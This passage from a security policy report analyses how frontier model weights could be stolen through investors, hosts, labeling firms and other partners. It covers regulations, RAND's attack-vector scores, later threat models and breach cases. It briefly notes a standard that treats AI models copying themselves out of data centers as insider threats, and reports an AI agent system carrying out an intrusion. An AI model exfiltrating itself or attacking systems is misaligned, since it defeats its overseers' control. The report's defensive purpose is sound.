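- involvement, other than by voting shares, in substantive decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data

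*Final CFIUS Regulations Are Effective Today*, a summary by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, notes an exemption for "excepted investors", certain investors with ties to selected allied countries.

The definition of technical information, which the legal reference site FindLaw reproduces, covers nonpublic knowledge of the design, location or operation of certain critical infrastructure, including its security weaknesses. It also covers nonpublic information needed to design, develop, test or produce a critical technology. It excludes financial information about a company's performance.

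The regulation uses two examples to show what counts as technical information. In the first, a foreign company buys 4% of a business that services a pipeline's control system, and the deal gives it access to the system's source code. The source code counts, despite the small stake. In the second, a foreign fund buys 5% of a business developing a critical technology and will hear when the business completes a prototype. This news does not count because it comes without technical details. By analogy, a developer could tell a foreign fund that it had finished training a model, but describing the training method might bring the investment under review.

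This depends on whether the model is a critical technology, a category that largely follows US export-control lists. The infrastructure part of the definition covers only the kinds of infrastructure listed in an appendix, which may not include a rented data center. If it doesn't, a foreign investor might learn the location of a site that holds weights without receiving "technical information" in the legal sense. Monthly spending on each supplier could also fall outside the definition because it is financial information, even though it would be useful to an attacker. The rules don't apply to American investors, even those who protect their files poorly.

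An observer's seat can bring a deal under review even if CFIUS finds that the investor has no control. A common solution, according to the NVCA's notes, is a side letter in which the foreign investor agrees, among other things, not to have an observer. The template also has an optional clause that forbids the company from giving foreign investors technical information. Because it may be unclear what counts as technical information, the notes suggest that some companies would do better to give foreign investors only financial information.

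The template's confidentiality clause lets an investor pass information to its own stockholders in the ordinary course of business, as long as it directs them to keep the information confidential. A sovereign wealth fund, which invests on behalf of a government, could arguably share a developer's plans with that government if it signed the clause unchanged. GIC, a fund owned by the government of Singapore, was one of two lead investors in Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026, according to AllMind. The template doesn't establish what GIC can see or share, because a fund of its size negotiates its own terms and side letters are private. But a developer would need to change the clause before taking money from any state, including those with capable intelligence services.

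### What Anthropic's stock-market listing changed

Under the NVCA template, an investor's rights to reports, inspections and an observer all end immediately before a company's initial public offering. According to the template's notes, a listed company can tell investors only what it files with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. Anthropic filed its investors' rights agreement with its prospectus. If that agreement follows the template, Anthropic's private shareholders lost these rights when the company listed in November 2026.

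The duty of confidentiality continues after other terms end, but investors don't automatically have to delete what they already have. A fund that received Anthropic's budget in early 2026 may still have it on the same server, and plans for data centers that open in 2027 or 2028 would still be useful to a thief. Investors may also regain their right under Delaware law to inspect a company's records for a proper purpose, because the template's waiver of that right lasts only until the offering. A shareholder would still struggle to persuade a court that it had a proper purpose for seeing model weights.

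A public listing changes much less for investors that are also suppliers. Amazon and Google need information from Anthropic to host its models, and their contracts for computing and finance continue whether or not its shares are listed.

Meanwhile, everyone else can learn more. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) reported in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that the filing revealed $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic also published 33 exhibits, including a chip lease, two office leases and its financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google. Rijo found large parts of the commercial agreements blacked out, including chip prices and the units of capacity behind Amazon's funding. SEC rules allow companies to redact terms that they treat as confidential and that are not material to investors. An attacker can therefore identify important suppliers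 from public documents, but would have to look elsewhere for the details of each site.

Listed companies must publish regular financial reports, and in 2023 the SEC adopted a rule requiring them to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material. The theft of a frontier model's weights would very likely qualify. The rule allows delays for national security, and a company can't report a theft it hasn't noticed. Even so, a listed developer would find it much harder than a private one to keep such a theft secret.

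## Threat models and expert estimates of theft through partners

Contracts and filings show what partners may access, but not how hard it would be to steal a model through them. Threat models address this more directly by listing who might attack a system, what the attackers want and which routes they could take. Some also estimate how likely each route is to work. RAND's 2024 study did all of this for model weights, and many later threat models use its security levels or attacker classes.

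### How RAND made its estimates

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six were government security specialists, six were prominent figures in the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialized in insider threats. No group specifically represented cloud hosts, chip makers or labeling firms, although some of the security-industry experts may have worked for such companies. The estimates probably reflect developers' views of their partners more than the partners' own views.

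RAND compiled 38 attack vectors in nine categories from the interviews and published literature. An attack vector is a method that brings an attacker closer to the weights. RAND included a vector if a real attack had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for attacks using it that had never become public.

The experts then estimated how well five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states, could carry out each attack. These classes correspond to the five security levels. RAND defined the two state classes by their resources. A standard state operation has up to about 100 skilled people, a year and $10 million, and the top cyber powers can run more than 100 such operations a year. A top-priority operation can involve 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1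 billion.

Scores run from 1 to 5. A 1 means a single attempt has up to a 20% chance of success, and each further point raises that range by 20 percentage points, so a 5 means a chance of more than 80%.

RAND set the scores at what it considered the center of expert opinion, rather than by calculating averages. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, and most commented on only a minority of the vectors. RAND showed them its tentative scores, asked them to focus on any they thought were wrong, and held workshops where they could argue in person. It also disregarded claims that the evidence contradicted, such as a claim that an attack was infeasible for a group that had already carried it out. This is sensible, but it can only raise scores, because a known attack can show that a score is too low and no comparable evidence can show that one is too high.

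### Routes that run through partners

The table lists the vectors that most clearly involve partners. The scores come from RAND, but its experts did not sort vectors by type of partner, so the second column is this report's judgment about which kind of access each vector exploits.

| Route | Access | Amateurs | Opportunistic professionals | Syndicates and insiders | Standard state operations | Top-priority state operations |
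|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services and equipment | Supplier, host | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Tampering with the AI supply chain | Supplier, query | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Less secure extra copies | Holding, host | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Inputs that make a server run code | Query | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Direct physical access | Host | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Vendors with access to information | Information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
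| Approved access | Any | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Leverage over the organization | Investor or business ties | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

"Services and equipment" covers nearly everything a company buys, from AI chips and operating systems to chat software, printers and wiring. Attacks on the AI supply chain have the same scores and include tampering with the human labels on training data. A labeling contractor could therefore be useful to an attacker even though it can only converse with the model.

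The extra copies RAND had in mind were mainly ones that a security team has neglected or forgotten, such as backups, leftover files from training, or a researcher's temporary copy. A partner's licensed copy, like those Microsoft probably holds, may be at least as secure as the developer's, so the scores apply to it only if the partner guards it less carefully.

People often get physical access through maintenance or cleaning work, which need not involve the AI system as long as it gets them into the right room. In a rented data center, the host usually chooses those workers. Vendors with access to information include companies that store a developer's code, configure its servers or manage its cloud spending. An attacker who breaks into one of these companies can take the developer's data without entering the developer's own network.

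Approved access means that some or all of an organization's leaders knowingly let the attacker in, perhaps for money. Leverage is a subtler vector and the one most relevant to investors. An investor could promote a partnership that leads the developer to install another institution's software, and the developer might never realize that doing so had compromised its security. Criminals score 1 on leverage and the most capable states score 5. RAND generally introduced a defense at the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1, which helps explain why investor vetting first appears at SL4.

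Judging by these scores, deceiving the company's own employees is at least as easy for every class of attacker as any other route in the table, including those through partners. RAND scored it 3 for amateurs, 4 for opportunistic professionals and 5 for everyone else. But a developer can make direct attacks harder by training its employees and tightening its own logins, and those measures leave most of the partner routes as they were.

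### What the scores measure

The experts were estimating attacks on an average technology company with only SL1 protection, so these figures are not the chance that a frontier developer will lose its weights. If an attack was aimed at a particular defense, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts assumed that the company had it. The leading developers are probably better protected, so the scores may overstate the danger to them. But a small labeling vendor or maintenance firm could fit the experts' description quite well.

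RAND also counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the attacker get closer to the weights, even if other attacks had to follow. A complete theft is therefore less likely than any one score suggests. If a theft takes three independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success, the attacker succeeds at all three 34% of the time.

Repeated attempts have the opposite effect, because each score describes a single operation. If an attacker makes ten independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%, even though the attack would score only 1.

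The column for syndicates and insiders covers criminal hackers, terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees, and each score reflects whichever of them is best at that attack. A ransomware gang and an angry data-center technician have very different abilities, so no single attacker is likely to match every score in the column.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, such as stolen passwords and software flaws. They disagreed much more about supply chains, physical access and human spying, the categories that matter most for partners. They were also unsure about AI-specific attacks. Of the eight routes in the table, only the extra copies route falls into a category on which they largely agreed. The best-supported conclusion about partners is therefore that a poorly protected copy is dangerous, especially if a state wants it.

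The middling scores are hard to interpret because the experts disagreed. A 3 could mean that everyone expected roughly even odds, or that half the experts thought the attack nearly impossible and half thought it nearly certain. RAND heard opinions ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible" about model extraction, the attempt to reconstruct weights from a model's answers. The resulting scores of 2 and 3 for the two classes of state attacker look like moderate concern, but many of the experts may not have held that view.

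The experts also disagreed more about state attackers than about criminals. The 4s and 5s on the right of the table are therefore less certain than the 1s on the left, and a developer worried mainly about foreign intelligence services is relying on the most disputed figures.

Secrecy probably explains some of this. A former intelligence officer may know of operations that a company's security chief has never heard of, and may not be allowed to describe them. RAND thought its scores might be too low, partly because it assumed that states had methods unknown to any of its experts. States have often already paid for their tools, too. Outsiders might price a software exploit at $500,000, but an agency that developed it for an earlier target can reuse it for very little.

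Most of the analysis assumes a foreign state working in secret. Protecting weights is much harder in countries whose intelligence services are willing to use state power on their own soil. This is a reason to reassess the scores when a developer adds hosts in new countries, as Anthropic has planned to do in Europe and Asia.

Expert judgment is good evidence that an attack route exists, reasonable evidence of whether it requires a state's resources or only a criminal's, and weak evidence of how often attackers will use it. RAND knew of only one or two irreversible leaks of leading models, so its experts had almost nothing to check their estimates against. They also did not score individual partners, so we can't use their estimates to tell whether Anthropic's weights are safer with Amazon or CoreWeave.

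### How later threat models differ

Several later threat models start from the data center instead of the company that owns the weights. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. It considers three ways a file of several terabytes could leave the building: the main network, the separate management network, or a covert channel. Operators use a management network to monitor and repair servers, so in a rented data center the host may control a way out that the developer can't see. IAPS regards components made in China as especially risky but warns that products from elsewhere may also be vulnerable.

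The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats the data centers used to train frontier models as a distinct class of infrastructure because weights, algorithms and training data are concentrated there. Its threat model includes states and sophisticated insiders. SecurityWeek concluded from Lava Labs' ranking of AI data center risks that companies can't reuse the design of their existing data centers. If so, a host's good record with ordinary customers is weaker evidence than it seems that the host can protect model weights.

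Standards bodies are also working on the security of AI data centers. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, builds on earlier work on scientific supercomputers to look for gaps in that security. NIST's agenda for a July workshop (2026) included talks on SL3 and SL5 standards, so standards bodies are beginning to consider the levels from the 2024 study.

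In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) start with the losses an organization can't accept, rather than a list of threats, and then choose limits on people and technology that would prevent those losses. The design choices they consider include the flow of materials and the presence of people, which in practice means deliveries and technicians. This approach is well suited to the risk of theft through partners, since a rule about who may be alone with a server also covers attacks that nobody has thought of. But it is better at producing design rules than probabilities, so it can complement expert scores but not replace them.

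RAND limited its study to theft, copying and imitation of the weights, but other work covers more threats. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program that would also protect AI systems from sabotage and malicious modification. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) includes research secrets, the data that goes into models and the outputs that come out. It also classes AI models that try to copy themselves out of a data center as a kind of insider threat, although the first draft has no defenses specific to this threat.

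The draft standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose participants include security staff from frontier developers, government specialists and data-center operators. Their participation fills part of the gap in the 2024 interviews. The standard's main scenario is a developer close to automating AI research, whose models are worth more for internal work than for serving customers. Such a developer could keep its best model on a network with no outside connections. Resellers and public-facing hosts would then matter much less, but the developer would still need chips, buildings and people to repair them.

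Thiergart and colleagues therefore propose strict rules for the remaining partners. A vendor's technician could enter a protected area only with a constant escort, and security requirements would extend to suppliers' own suppliers. They also point out that the threat models behind commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks. A chip maker can therefore keep all its security promises and still leave the weights exposed to the host's staff.

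The 2024 scores for weaker attackers may also be out of date. An earlier RAND trial had found that people generally struggled with hacking tasks even with AI assistance, and almost never succeeded at the harder ones. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, found that the AI available by April 2026 had made hacking abilities much more widely accessible, even to people without special expertise. Amateurs score 1 on six of the eight partner routes in the table. Some of those scores are probably too low now, particularly for attacks that mostly involve finding software flaws. AI is less obviously helpful for attacks that require physical entry. Small vendors are the most exposed to this change, because many of them have never had to defend themselves against skilled attackers.

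Estimates for information access were already high. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, applied the 2024 framework to the techniques developers use to build better models and identified 44 attack vectors. Participants rated human spying and weaknesses in a company's own staff and procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. In the 2024 study, amateurs scored 1 for bribery, extortion and every other form of human spying. The difference makes sense because an engineer can explain a technique in conversation but can't pass on a terabyte of weights that way. A partner can therefore be a serious risk to a developer's research but only a minor risk to its weights.

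RAND considered SL5 unattainable in 2024, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that builders could construct an SL5 facility for running trained models today. The design uses proven technologies, including data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. The facility would be purpose-built and is recommended for uses such as national security and emergency response. Developers serve most of their customers from ordinary rented data centers, which the new finding does not make safer.

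### Adding up risk across partners

A developer can't tell from RAND's scores how likely a particular partner is to lose the weights in a given year, but an invented example shows how such risks would combine. Suppose the developer has a 2% chance each year of losing the weights from its own systems, four partners each have a 1% chance, and a fifth has a 10% chance. If these risks are independent, the chance of no theft in a year is 0.98 × 0.99⁴ × 0.90, or 84.7%, so the chance of at least one is 15.3%.

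If the developer made its own systems perfectly secure, the total risk would still be 13.5%. If it instead dropped all four of the safer partners, the total would be 11.8%. Halving the weak partner's risk, from 10% to 5%, would reduce the total more than either change, to 10.6%.

This seems to be a strong argument for concentrating on the weakest partner, but it depends on the assumptions. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

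| Assumption | Total risk | With a perfect developer | With the weak partner's risk halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All risks are independent | 15.3% | 13.5% | 10.6% |
| One attacker picks the easiest route | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| The four safer partners' risk all comes from one shared vendor | 12.7% | 10.9% | 7.8% |
| One in five breaches at the weak partner leads to the weights, through the developer's systems | 7.7% | 3.9% | 6.8% |

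Multiplying the probabilities assumes that thefts are independent, but thieves look for the weakest target. If a single attacker makes one attempt a year and always chooses the target most likely to fall, the total risk equals the weak partner's risk, and the developer can't lower it by improving its own security. Securing the partner lowers the total a great deal at first, but if the partner's risk fell to 0.5%, the attacker would target the developer instead, and the total would remain at the developer's 2%.

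For the same reason, a low estimate of the risk of theft through a partner may not stay accurate. The partner may have had few attacks in recent years because attackers had easier targets, and once those targets improve their security, attackers will focus more on the partner. If attackers can switch targets, a developer that halves the risk at its weakest partner should therefore expect a smaller benefit than it would calculate by treating each partner's risk as independent.

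The easiest route also depends on who is attacking. A criminal group might find it easiest to bribe a contractor, while an intelligence agency might already have access to equipment the host uses. Attackers may also not know which partner is least secure, which is one reason the plans and supplier lists sent to investors could be useful to them. Because there are many attackers and some are badly informed, the real risk probably falls between the values in the first two rows of the table.

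A vendor shared by several partners can lower or raise the total. If the four safer partners all use the same company for remote maintenance, and each partner's entire 1% risk comes from that company, they share a single 1% risk instead of having four separate ones, and the total falls to 12.7%. But one break-in would expose all four partners at once, along with any other developers they serve, and improving security at only one of the four would barely reduce the total. If the partners had instead left the vendor out of their estimates, and it added a separate 3% risk, the original total would rise to 17.8%.

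The last row matters most in deciding where to spend money. In this row, the 10% is the chance that someone breaks into the weak partner, and the assumption is that only one break-in in five leads to the weights. The intruder has to use what it finds there to get into the developer's own systems, so perfect security at the developer would now stop that attack too. The total risk would then be 3.9%, much lower than the 6.8% from halving the partner's risk.

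Reading RAND's scores as chances of a completed theft overlooks this difference. The right assumption depends on the partner's access. The full 10% is appropriate for a cloud company with its own copy of the weights, while roughly the figure in the last row is appropriate for an investor that has only a list of data centers.

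## Leaks and breaches through model recipients, hosts and contractors

The two leaks of leading models that RAND cited, Meta's LLaMA and a Mistral model, both came from people who had received the weights with permission. Later incidents at partners look more like ordinary data breaches, in which intruders took passwords, customer records or a developer's secrets. An October 2026 breach at the hosting company Fireworks AI falls between these leaks and ordinary data breaches, because the intruders reached some customers' weights but may not have obtained a complete model.

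### Two models that recipients leaked

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 as a family of four language models for research, the largest with 65 billion weights. Universities, government bodies, civil society groups and industrial laboratories could apply for access. Meta considered each application separately and let successful applicants download the files under a license that banned commercial use. These applicants then had their own copies of the weights, and only the license stopped them from passing the files on.

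About a week later, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a link that let anyone download the models through file sharing. The leaker was almost certainly an approved researcher or someone who had received the files from one. The link was public and news sites soon wrote about it, so Meta didn't need an investigation to discover the leak. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted copies, but file sharing has no central server to shut down. Within another week, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software that ran the smaller models on a laptop.

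Two US senators wrote to Meta in June 2023 to criticize its precautions. Meta defended its approach, and in July it released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download instead of choosing recipients more strictly. The leak may or may not have influenced that decision.

Mistral had given a few business customers early copies of a model so that they could start working with it quickly. On January 28, 2024, an unknown user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Users who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's products. Three days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. He called it an old model, which Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2.

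Mensch also said that the leaked copy was quantized and watermarked. A quantized model stores each weight with fewer digits, which makes the file much smaller, usually with little loss of quality. At five bits per weight, a 70-billion-weight model takes up about 44 gigabytes. Copying it out takes six minutes at one gigabit per second, compared with more than two hours for a terabyte, so a limit on data transfers would have to be much stricter to catch it. Giving an early-access customer a quantized model to save on hardware therefore also makes the model easier to steal.

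A watermark, a hidden mark that identifies a copy, may have helped Mistral trace the leak to a particular customer, although Mensch did not explain how the company traced it. A developer that gives every recipient an identical file has less evidence for tracing a leak. A watermark can't recover a file once it has leaked. Mensch didn't publicly demand the removal of Mistral's file, and suggested in a comment on Hugging Face that the uploader might consider crediting the company.

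Neither leak did much obvious damage. Both models were weaker than the best closed models of their time, and Meta soon gave away a better one. But the leaks show that weights can leak even when a developer limits who receives them. Meta's model leaked in about a week although Meta had vetted the recipients, and Mistral had chosen only a few recipients for its model, which leaked within roughly four months of being trained. Such leaks aren't inevitable, since Microsoft has probably held some of OpenAI's weights for years without a publicly known leak. A company with billions of dollars at stake has better reasons to guard a copy than an individual researcher does, but it also has many more people who could leak it.

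### Fireworks AI and its customers

Fireworks runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. It specializes in open models, but customers can also train their own versions on its machines, which gives Fireworks access to those versions as their host. There is no public sign that it hosted Claude or GPT, but it provided training and inference for Cursor, a coding company that now belongs to SpaceX.

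On October 6, 2026, Fireworks found that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) compares Fireworks' bulletins with its customers' notices. In the first bulletin, Fireworks reported that the intruder had reached API keys and other secrets that a limited number of customers had stored for evaluation jobs. Fireworks had no evidence at that point that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic.

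A second break-in came through one of Fireworks' partners. On October 23, attackers broke into a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and a day later they used that access to reach Fireworks' development machines and run a program there (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). The breach involved tens of thousands of files, according to one unnamed person quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article.

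By November 9, Fireworks had revised its account of the first break-in to say that, for a limited set of accounts, the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". David takes the last item to mean incomplete model weights. On that reading, the attackers did reach customer weights, though it is unclear what Fireworks meant by "incomplete".

The bulletin's wording could mean that some of the files were missing, in which case the thief may have nothing that runs. It could also mean that the models were still in training, as 杨 (2026) translates it in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a Chinese report on the bulletin. Developers save copies regularly during training, and a late one may work nearly as well as the finished model. "Affected" is also vague, since an intruder can open a file without keeping a copy. Fireworks did not publicly identify the customers or describe the models. If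 these were retrained versions of open models, as seems likely given its business, a thief could already download most of what went into them, and the customers would mainly have lost the value of their own training.

The customers' notices are mostly about other losses:

- **Uber** had set up a cloud environment for Fireworks that contained drivers' license data. An attacker used the vendor's valid credentials to read it, and Uber's alerts didn't go off. State filings counted nearly 7,900 people, according to Stan (2026), in *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI*.
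- **Notion**, which makes workplace software, lost AI chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of its customers' workspaces. Most could not be linked to a particular customer, according to Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*. Notion used Fireworks to classify chats and run open models, so it may have had no secret weights there to lose.
- **Cursor** lost records of coding sessions, and the attacker then moved on into its own internal tools.

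Cursor's case is the most relevant to weight theft because the attacker got from a vendor's systems into its customer's. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a read-only storage area containing session records for training models. A few of those records included login credentials that nobody had removed. The attacker used them to enter some of the online services that Cursor's staff use, and from there reached archived source code and customer support data.

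On October 29 the attacker used another stolen credential to plant a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's extension marketplace. It was available for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it. Anthropic had not published that copy, and its own product had no flaw. Programmers trust tools like this with their code and often their passwords, so a tampered copy that reached an engineer at a frontier developer could give an attacker a way into the company's systems.

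Cursor did not mention model weights, either as stolen or as safe. Its report that production systems were unaffected is some reassurance, but those systems may not include models in training at Fireworks. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any of the "incomplete models" belonged to Cursor.

Fireworks detected the first intrusion itself and, according to 杨, caught the second on the day it happened. It attributed the attacks to criminals who resell stolen access to language models, a practice known as LLMjacking. Greig reports that Google's security researchers have seen this kind of theft generate more than $100,000 in charges in a day. Charges that large are bound to attract attention, but copying a weights file once doesn't create them.

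Afterwards, Fireworks replaced the affected credentials, tightened its internal network and moved some training jobs to a more isolated environment. For some services, it also temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves. It found no impact on its main inference service or two other products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026). By mid-November it had not explained how the intruder first obtained credentials. Cursor moved all its inference elsewhere, cut off Fireworks' access to shared data and replaced every credential in its internal systems. Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks and deleted its data there.

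Hugging Face, another host, had a breach that July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system carried out the intrusion from start to finish and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models but was still checking whether the intruder had reached partner or customer data.

### What labeling contractors do and see

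Labeling contractors supply much of the human judgment used to train a model. A developer usually hires a specialist firm to recruit the workers, and may use several firms at once. Each worker receives written instructions and opens a web page connected to the model. In a common task, the worker types a question, gets two answers, chooses the better one and explains why. In other tasks, the worker writes an example of a good answer, or writes a difficult problem and a checklist for grading attempts at it.

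The developer then trains the model to produce answers more like the ones people preferred. The weights can stay on the developer's servers, because the worker's browser only needs to send text and display a reply.

OpenAI trained a predecessor of ChatGPT with about 40 contractors, hired through the freelancing site Upwork and the labeling firm Scale AI, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). About 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's feedback platforms in the year to April 2026, more than a thousand times as many. Many labeling contractors work from home on their own computers, where neither the developer nor the labeling firm can see who else is looking at the screen.

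An individual worker may see what an unreleased model is good at, where it fails, and which faults the developer most wants to fix. The task instructions can reveal this even if they identify the developer only by a code name. The labeling firm's systems hold much more, which may include the instructions for every project, the finished training data, internal messages, and identity documents for thousands of workers. If the firm serves several competing developers, one break-in can expose all of them.

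A rival could use that material to improve its own models, and some of it may have cost millions of dollars to produce. But no one can rebuild a model's weights from labelers' instructions. The risk to weights comes mainly from incidental details, such as a test server's address or a login that someone pasted into a chat.

### Scale AI's customers leave after Meta's investment

Scale AI was for years the best-known data-labeling firm, with Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta among its customers. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. The deal created a problem for Scale's other customers even though nobody had hacked the company, because a competitor now owned almost half of a firm that knew what they were training their models to do.

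Reuters reported that Google, which had planned to pay Scale about $200 million that year, intended to end most of the relationship. OpenAI confirmed that it was winding down its work with Scale but said it had started doing so before Scale's deal with Meta. Scale said it remained independent and would continue to protect its customers' data. There is no public evidence that Meta received any of that data, but customers could not easily check.

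Shortly after the deal, Business Insider found that Scale had kept instructions for projects with Google, Meta and xAI in online documents that anyone with the link could open. Reporters read thousands of pages, some marked confidential, including material on how Google had used ChatGPT's answers to try to improve its chatbot, Bard. Scale turned off public sharing and promised to investigate. The documents would have been useful to a competitor, but no one reported that they had helped anyone reach a model's weights.

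The customers' reaction suggests that developers care a lot about what labeling firms know. But leaving Scale protected only their future projects, because the people who had worked on earlier ones still remembered them. It also sent business to younger rivals that had grown very quickly, including Mercor, and in hindsight these were not obviously safer.

### The Mercor breach

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists to write and grade training material, and its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In this report's terms, Mercor had information access and its workers had query access.

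Mercor's breach began with LiteLLM, a free program that lets software send requests to many AI models through a single interface. On March 24, 2026, attackers who had obtained the project's publishing credentials released two malicious versions designed to collect passwords and keys from any computer that installed them. The project's maintainers and the site that distributed the program removed both versions within hours. On March 31, Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected.

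An extortion group calling itself Lapsus$ then claimed to have taken about four terabytes of data from Mercor, including source code, a database, recorded interviews and identity documents. TechCrunch examined a sample and found what appeared to be internal messages and support tickets, along with videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor confirmed the incident and its link to LiteLLM, but at the time it would not confirm that Lapsus$ had the data or how much had been taken. The sample shows that the group had some data, but not that it had four terabytes, and extortionists have a reason to exaggerate.

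If the four-terabyte figure is right, the data taken was several times the size of Claude's weights in 2023. Copying that much over a one-gigabit connection would take almost nine hours, and Mercor evidently didn't stop it. A firm that can lose this much data without noticing would be an unsafe place to keep a model, though nothing in the claims or Mercor's statement suggests that it had one.

Wired reported in April that Meta had paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data, and said that its users' data was not affected. It had been stricter with Mixpanel, a company that analyzed how people used its website, after a breach there in November 2025. OpenAI found no evidence of effects outside Mixpanel's systems but still stopped using the company and expanded its security reviews of other vendors.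 An analytics tool is fairly easy to replace, but dropping a labeling firm in the middle of a project may delay a developer's next model. The developer therefore has a reason to be more lenient with the labeling firm, even though that firm knows more about its work.

### Unauthorized use of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and offered it only to selected organizations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that members of a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. One member worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models and so already had permission to use some of them.

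The group guessed the model's online address, reportedly with help from the Mercor leak. If the leak did help, the thieves took information about Mercor's customers, which Mercor had not confirmed. But the group might have guessed the address without the leak, since company naming schemes are often predictable.

An address alone would not normally be enough to gain access, because a server should also require a credential. The group could have used the contractor's existing permissions or the API key that, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report*, labeling contractors obtained. The report describes two weeks of misuse, which matches the time between April 7 and Bloomberg's article on April 21. Anthropic and Bloomberg are probably describing the same incident, though Anthropic's account concerns labeling and Bloomberg's concerns evaluation.

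The group told Bloomberg that it wanted to try new models, not to cause harm, and it proved its access with screenshots and a live demonstration. The intrusion was deliberate, unlike the incidents caused by errors in evaluators' test environments. Anthropic had not noticed it, so its 90-minute response came only after the group had had access for two weeks.

Anthropic said that it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that the activity had gone beyond that environment or affected its own systems. This early statement deserves some caution, because Fireworks also first reported no evidence that an intruder had reached its customers' models, then found a month later that one had. But Anthropic's later account still reported no theft of weights, and query access would not have given the group a file to copy.

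The incident shows how little a developer may know about activity in a vendor's environment. Anthropic had restricted the model to a short list of organizations, but anyone who could use the accounts of the contractors who tested it could also use the model.

### The cases compared

The table separates the three kinds of loss. "None known" means that no public account describes such a loss.

| Case | Partner's access | Weights | Unauthorized use | Disclosure | How it came to light |
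|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Holding | Complete models | Not needed | None known | The leaker posted a public link |
| Mistral, 2024 | Holding | Complete quantized model | Not needed | None known | The leaker uploaded it publicly |
| Scale AI, 2025 | Query, information | None known | None known | Confidential project documents | Reporters opened the documents |
| Mercor, 2026 | Query, information | None known | None known at Mercor | Up to four terabytes claimed, amount unconfirmed | Mercor's statement and the thieves' claims |
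| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Query | None, according to Anthropic | About two weeks | None known | An outside tip |
| Fireworks, 2026 | Host | Incomplete models from some accounts | A program run on its machines | Keys, billing records, datasets | Fireworks noticed misuse of its credentials |

The losses closely match the access each partner had. Complete models leaked only from recipients that had their own copies, and the labeling firms lost a lot of information but are not known to have lost any weights. With only six cases, though, this could easily be a coincidence, and the six include only cases that became public.

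Money and attention also motivated much of this activity. The people who leaked LLaMA and the Mistral model wanted others to have them. Lapsus$ wanted Mercor to pay, and the LLMjackers wanted computing time to sell. None of them had both the motive and the patience to steal a closed frontier model and keep the theft secret.

### Thefts that would not appear

A state that stole a frontier model would have good reasons to hide the theft. It could run the model on its own computers, where the developer would not see the traffic. Publicity would prompt the developer to close the route before the state could use it to steal the next model. The theft could still be discovered if the developer found traces in its logs, a defector disclosed it, or an intelligence agency noticed the stolen copy in use, though the agency might keep the discovery secret to protect its source.

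The lack of known cases is good evidence against many quiet thefts only if such thefts usually become public, and the experts RAND interviewed thought that most top state operations never do. In an invented example where the public eventually hears of one quiet theft in ten, the chance of hearing about neither of two thefts is 0.9², or 81%, and the chance of hearing about none of five is 59%. If the public instead hears of half of all quiet thefts, the chance of hearing about none of five is only 3%.

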